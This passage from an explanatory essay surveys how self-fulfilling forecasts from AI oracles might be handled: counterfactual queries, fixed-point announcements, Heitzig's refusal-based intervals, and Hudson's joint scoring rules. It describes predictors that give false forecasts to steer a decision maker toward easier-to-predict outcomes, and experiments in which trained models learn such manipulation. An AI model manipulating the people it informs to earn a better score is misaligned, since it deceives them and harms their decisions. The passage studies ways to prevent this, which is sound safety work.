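A defender of counterfactual queries can admit this and still prefer the 40%. That figure correctly describes the startup's chances without the oracle's influence, which an investor might want to know when deciding whether the oracle is helping. The error is also limited in this example, because the announced and resulting chances never differ by more than about nine percentage points. In the harbour example, a forecast of what would happen if the fishers hadn't heard it was what they needed, since it persuaded them to stay in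 port.

The defender's other argument is about safety. Once developers have fixed the null output, only one probability is correct, so the predictor has nothing to choose. An oracle that allows for its own influence could accurately announce 10%, 80% or 90%, and the startup's future would depend on which it picked. Rubi and Johannes call an oracle consequence-blind if it ignores the effects of its predictions, and they consider this extremely desirable.

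This is a good reply when readers want a starting point for their own judgement, or when they hope to prevent what the oracle predicts. It doesn't help the lender, who needs to know the chance of success after the founder has read the forecast.

### Asking about every possible answer

In *The Scientist AI*, a non-technical overview of LawZero's project, Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues (2026) suggest a different kind of question. During training, people would ask the predictor only for the probability of an event "if you were to output q", for each of many values of q. For the startup, the replies would fill in the table above. The predictor doesn't choose q, so it can't make its estimates more accurate by steering the founder toward a convenient figure.

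In these questions, a definite figure replaces the removed answer, so they don't need a blank or a refusal. They still leave other parts of the supposed world unspecified, such as whether the oracle's earlier answers stand and what it will announce next week.

These counterfactual questions are also hard to answer well. Fornasiere and colleagues call evaluating them accurately an open problem, and Heitzig lists a similar one for his own proposal. Each startup receives only one forecast, so its record never shows what would have happened after a different one. Developers have to learn a whole curve of how outcomes vary with the forecast, whereas with random erasures they only have to learn about one alternative, the missing answer.

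They could learn it by announcing figures at random, but this would mean deliberately giving founders false forecasts. A company that would have a 90% chance if its founder read a forecast of 90% would have a 30.8% chance if the founder read 40% instead.

The predictor also has to treat the supposed output as an intervention, not as evidence that the company is unusually strong. Heitzig points out that a predictor can make this mistake only if it models the process that generates its own reports. If someone supplies the hypothetical figure from outside, conditioning on it and intervening on it give the same estimate.

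### Several consistent answers, or none

Once a predictor can estimate the effect of each possible answer, the scaffold can look for one that remains correct after its release. Bengio and colleagues write this condition as

q = Q(y | x, do(Q̃(y | x) = q)).

Here Q̃(y | x) is the figure that the scaffold releases. The equation requires the predictor to give the same figure after taking the figure's release into account. The predictor doesn't have to solve the equation, because the right-hand side has a single correct value for each q. A choice arises only when the scaffold decides which figure to release.

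The startup has three such figures, 10%, 80% and 90%, while the Covid-19 example has none. When no such figure exists, Bengio and colleagues suggest releasing the one that comes closest. In the simplest version of the Covid-19 example, distancing completely determines the outcome. If the forecast gives a 50% chance of many cases, people don't distance, so many cases are certain and the forecast is off by 50 points. If it gives 51%, people distance, cases stay low and the forecast is off by 51 points. The suggested rule therefore selects 50%, which leads to an outbreak, because it is one point more accurate.

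When there are several solutions, Bengio and colleagues let the scaffold choose by any explicit criterion that people can audit. They suggest, for example, preferring the figure with the lowest predicted risk of harm. If the harm is the startup's failure, the scaffold announces 90%.

This is a sensible choice for the founder, but it makes the predictor's harm estimates more influential. Suppose the predictor estimates that a leak of customers' data is about equally likely whether the announcement is 10% or 90%. A tiny error in either estimate could then decide whether the company will probably fail or succeed. Auditors could confirm that the scaffold followed its rule and still miss the error.

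Fornasiere and colleagues suggest choosing without regard to consequences, for example by picking the prediction that commits the least about the future. They don't define commitment, but if it means leaving the outcome as uncertain as possible, the scaffold would announce 80%, since 10% and 90% are both closer to certainty.

But 80% is unstable. If somebody repeatedly replaces the forecast with the chance it produces, a small error near 80% grows by about 17% each time. Forecasts that start at 79% eventually approach 10%, and those that start at 81% approach 90%. Near 10%, each round cuts a small error roughly in half. An announcement of 80% would be accurate if the oracle made it once, but it would be hard to maintain through repeated updates.

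### An interval built from a refusal

Heitzig's solution is to announce a set of probabilities, chosen by a rule that leaves the oracle no discretion. Let f(C) be the chance of success after the founder receives the set C. For a single figure, this is the same as before, so f({p}) = g(p). C can also be empty, which Heitzig interprets as a refusal to answer. A set is self-consistent in his sense if

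C = {f(C′) : C′ ⊆ C}.

In other words, the set contains exactly the chances that could result from announcing any part of it, including the empty part.

Counting the reactions to every part of a set means that adding figures to the set never removes a possible reaction. The Knaster–Tarski theorem then guarantees that a smallest self-consistent set exists. The oracle can look for it by starting with the empty set. The first round adds the chance that follows a refusal, the second adds the chance that follows an announcement of that figure, and so on. The smallest set can't be empty, because it includes the reaction to a refusal. If the forecast has no effect on the event, all the reactions are the same and the set contains only the ordinary probability.

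The smallest set may not be a single interval. In Heitzig's version of the example, a wide range unsettles the founder and moves the chance of success toward 40%, which is also the chance after a refusal. The smallest set then covers everything from 10% to about 26%, plus isolated points up to 40%. Such a forecast would be hard to read, so Heitzig also considers allowing only intervals.

He proves that, under two conditions, the reported interval runs from the chance after a refusal to the self-fulfilling figure that repeated forecasts would approach, starting from that chance. First, the resulting chance must vary continuously with the announced figure and never fall when the figure rises. Second, announcing a range must never lead to a chance outside those that its individual figures would produce.

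Heitzig's unsettled founder violates the condition on ranges, but the result applies if the founder instead treats a range as its midpoint. In that case, if a refusal leads to a 40% chance of success, the successive forecasts are 40%, 30.8%, 22.7%, 17.0% and 13.6%, and approach 10%. The oracle reports "10% to 40%". If a refusal leads to an 85% chance, the forecasts rise slowly toward 90%, and the oracle reports "85% to 90%".

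The formula for g is the same in both cases, and only the founder's reaction to a refusal has changed. So the null output still determines which self-fulfilling figure the oracle reports. Near the unstable figure of 80%, a small difference in that reaction has a large effect:

| Chance after a refusal | Reported interval | Chance after the founder reads the interval |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | 10% to 40% | 18.5% |
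| 79% | 10% to 79% | 35.5% |
| 81% | 81% to 90% | 86.0% |
| 85% | 85% to 90% | 87.9% |

A slightly different wording of the refusal could easily move the founder's reaction from 81% to 79%. The oracle's report would then reduce the real chance of success from 86.0% to 35.5%. A two-point error in the predictor's estimate of that reaction would do the same. The rule prevents the oracle from choosing between equilibria directly, but a biased estimate of what happens after a refusal could have much the same effect. Developers can at least check this estimate by randomly replacing some answers with refusals, as they would for a counterfactual oracle.

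Heitzig rejects extending the interval from the chance after a refusal to the nearest stable figure, because repeated forecasts may lead to a different one. For example, if the chance after a refusal is 60%, the nearest stable figure is 90%. But announcing 60% leads to a chance of 54.2%, which is outside the interval from 60% to 90%, and later forecasts fall toward 10%.

One end of Heitzig's interval is the answer to the counterfactual query when the null output is a refusal. The other end is the chance that would result if forecasts kept allowing for their own effects. When a refusal leads to a 40% chance, the interval includes the real chance, unlike the single figure, but it is 30 points wide. A lender might learn as much from a 40% forecast with a note that the founder hasn't yet reacted to it.

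### Including every self-fulfilling figure

Heitzig also offers a variant that treats the self-fulfilling figures alike. It reports the smallest self-consistent set that contains all of them and the chance after a refusal. For the startup, this is the interval from 10% to 90%, whether a refusal leads to 40% or to 85%. The null output affects the report only if it leads to a chance outside this range. If it leads to 5%, for example, the interval runs from 5% to 90%.

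But the interval, from 10% to 90%, is 80 points wide, compared with 30 points when the original rule starts from 40% and five when it starts from 85%. A founder learns very little from it about the chance of success.

The wide interval can also do harm. If the founder reacts to its midpoint, the effect is the same as if the oracle had announced 50%, and the startup's real chance becomes 41.7%. That is about half the 85% chance it would have had if the oracle had refused to answer. Requiring the report to be self-consistent doesn't prevent this, because 41.7% lies well inside the interval.

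Heitzig describes the choice between the two versions as a modelling decision between saying as little as possible and treating all the equilibria alike. Developers make that decision in advance rather than leaving it to the oracle. The variant seems better if developers can't predict how people will react to a refusal, and the original seems better if they can measure that reaction and readers need a narrower answer.

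Neither fits directly into a system like that of Bengio and colleagues, whose scaffold releases a single number. Heitzig instead suggests using an interval inside the guardrail, where its upper end could be a cautious estimate of harm.

### Forecasts that keep the response fixed

Another way to avoid removing the answer is to forecast the outcome separately for each response people might make. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* proves that such forecasts have a unique correct value if the forecast affects the outcome only through the response, and nothing else influences both the response and the outcome. The oracle would predict many Covid-19 cases without distancing and few with it. Policy makers who read both forecasts may change their policy, but this doesn't change what each policy would lead to.

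This method needs no null output, but the forecast must not affect the outcome in any other way. If the public also reads the forecast and stays at home voluntarily, the number of cases without official distancing again depends on the forecast. The method also doesn't help much with a bank run, because a bank run consists of the depositors' own responses.

As in the intensive care example, an ordinary scoring rule can still reward a false forecast. Hudson repeats a numerical case from Othman and Sandholm in which a decision maker has two options. The first leads to a good outcome 50% of the time and the second 25%. If the predictor is honest, the decision maker picks the first option, and the predictor's expected logarithmic score is −0.693. If the predictor falsely gives the first option a 20% chance of a good outcome, the decision maker picks the second, whose outcome is easier to predict,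 and the expected score rises to −0.562.

Hudson's joint scoring rules remove this gain by subtracting a rival's score from each predictor's own. Suppose an honest rival reports 50% for the first option, and the decision maker believes the more favourable forecast for each option. The decision maker then picks the first option. The liar scores −0.916 and the rival −0.693, so the liar's net score is −0.223. If both predictors lie, both net scores are zero, and either predictor could gain 0.223 by telling the truth.

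A commenter on *Safe predictive agents with joint scoring rules*, a forum post about the method, asked whether competing predictors might instead try to make the world harder to predict. The reply was that this would hurt all the predictors equally and so cancel out too.

Hudson tested the method in a small simulated environment with eight possible actions, eight possible outcomes and eight variables describing the situation. A randomly generated neural network determined the true probabilities. The decision maker usually, but not always, took the action with the best predicted results. During training, the models received credit for influencing that decision, which gave them a strong incentive to manipulate it.

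Models trained without competition became the most accurate about the actions the decision maker took, because they steered it toward predictable ones. Their accuracy across all eight actions rose at first and then dropped sharply, and the decision maker's results stopped improving. With joint scoring, both kinds of accuracy increased and the results kept improving.

In a second experiment, Hudson began with models that had already learned to manipulate the decision maker. Jointly scoring two slightly different predictions from the same model removed this behaviour faster and more thoroughly than simply ending the credit for influencing decisions. Hudson suspects this is because the models learned from a wider range of actions. The main results held with a different scoring rule, with more than two predictors, and when the models first trained on historical data.

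These experiments are encouraging, but they use a toy environment with a short, complete list of actions. Hudson describes a professor who asks for forecasts about several restaurants without specifying what to order. A predictor could still influence which dish the professor chooses, and so how much the professor enjoys lunch. Listing every dish at every restaurant reduces this influence but creates many more options. Hudson shows that the decision maker can search them by repeatedly comparing one half of the list with the other, so 1,024 options require ten comparisons.

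For a single forecast that isn't tied to an action, *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* proposes scoring an estimate of the gap between the forecast and the probability it brings about. For example, suppose two startups in the same position receive the same forecast p, and their outcomes y₁ and y₂ are independent, with 1 for success and 0 for failure. The score

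−(p − y₁)(p − y₂)

then has an expected value of −(p − g(p))². Unlike the quadratic score in the bank example, it doesn't reward a forecast for making the outcome more certain. But 10%, 80% and 90% all receive the maximum expected score of zero, so developers still need another rule to choose between them.
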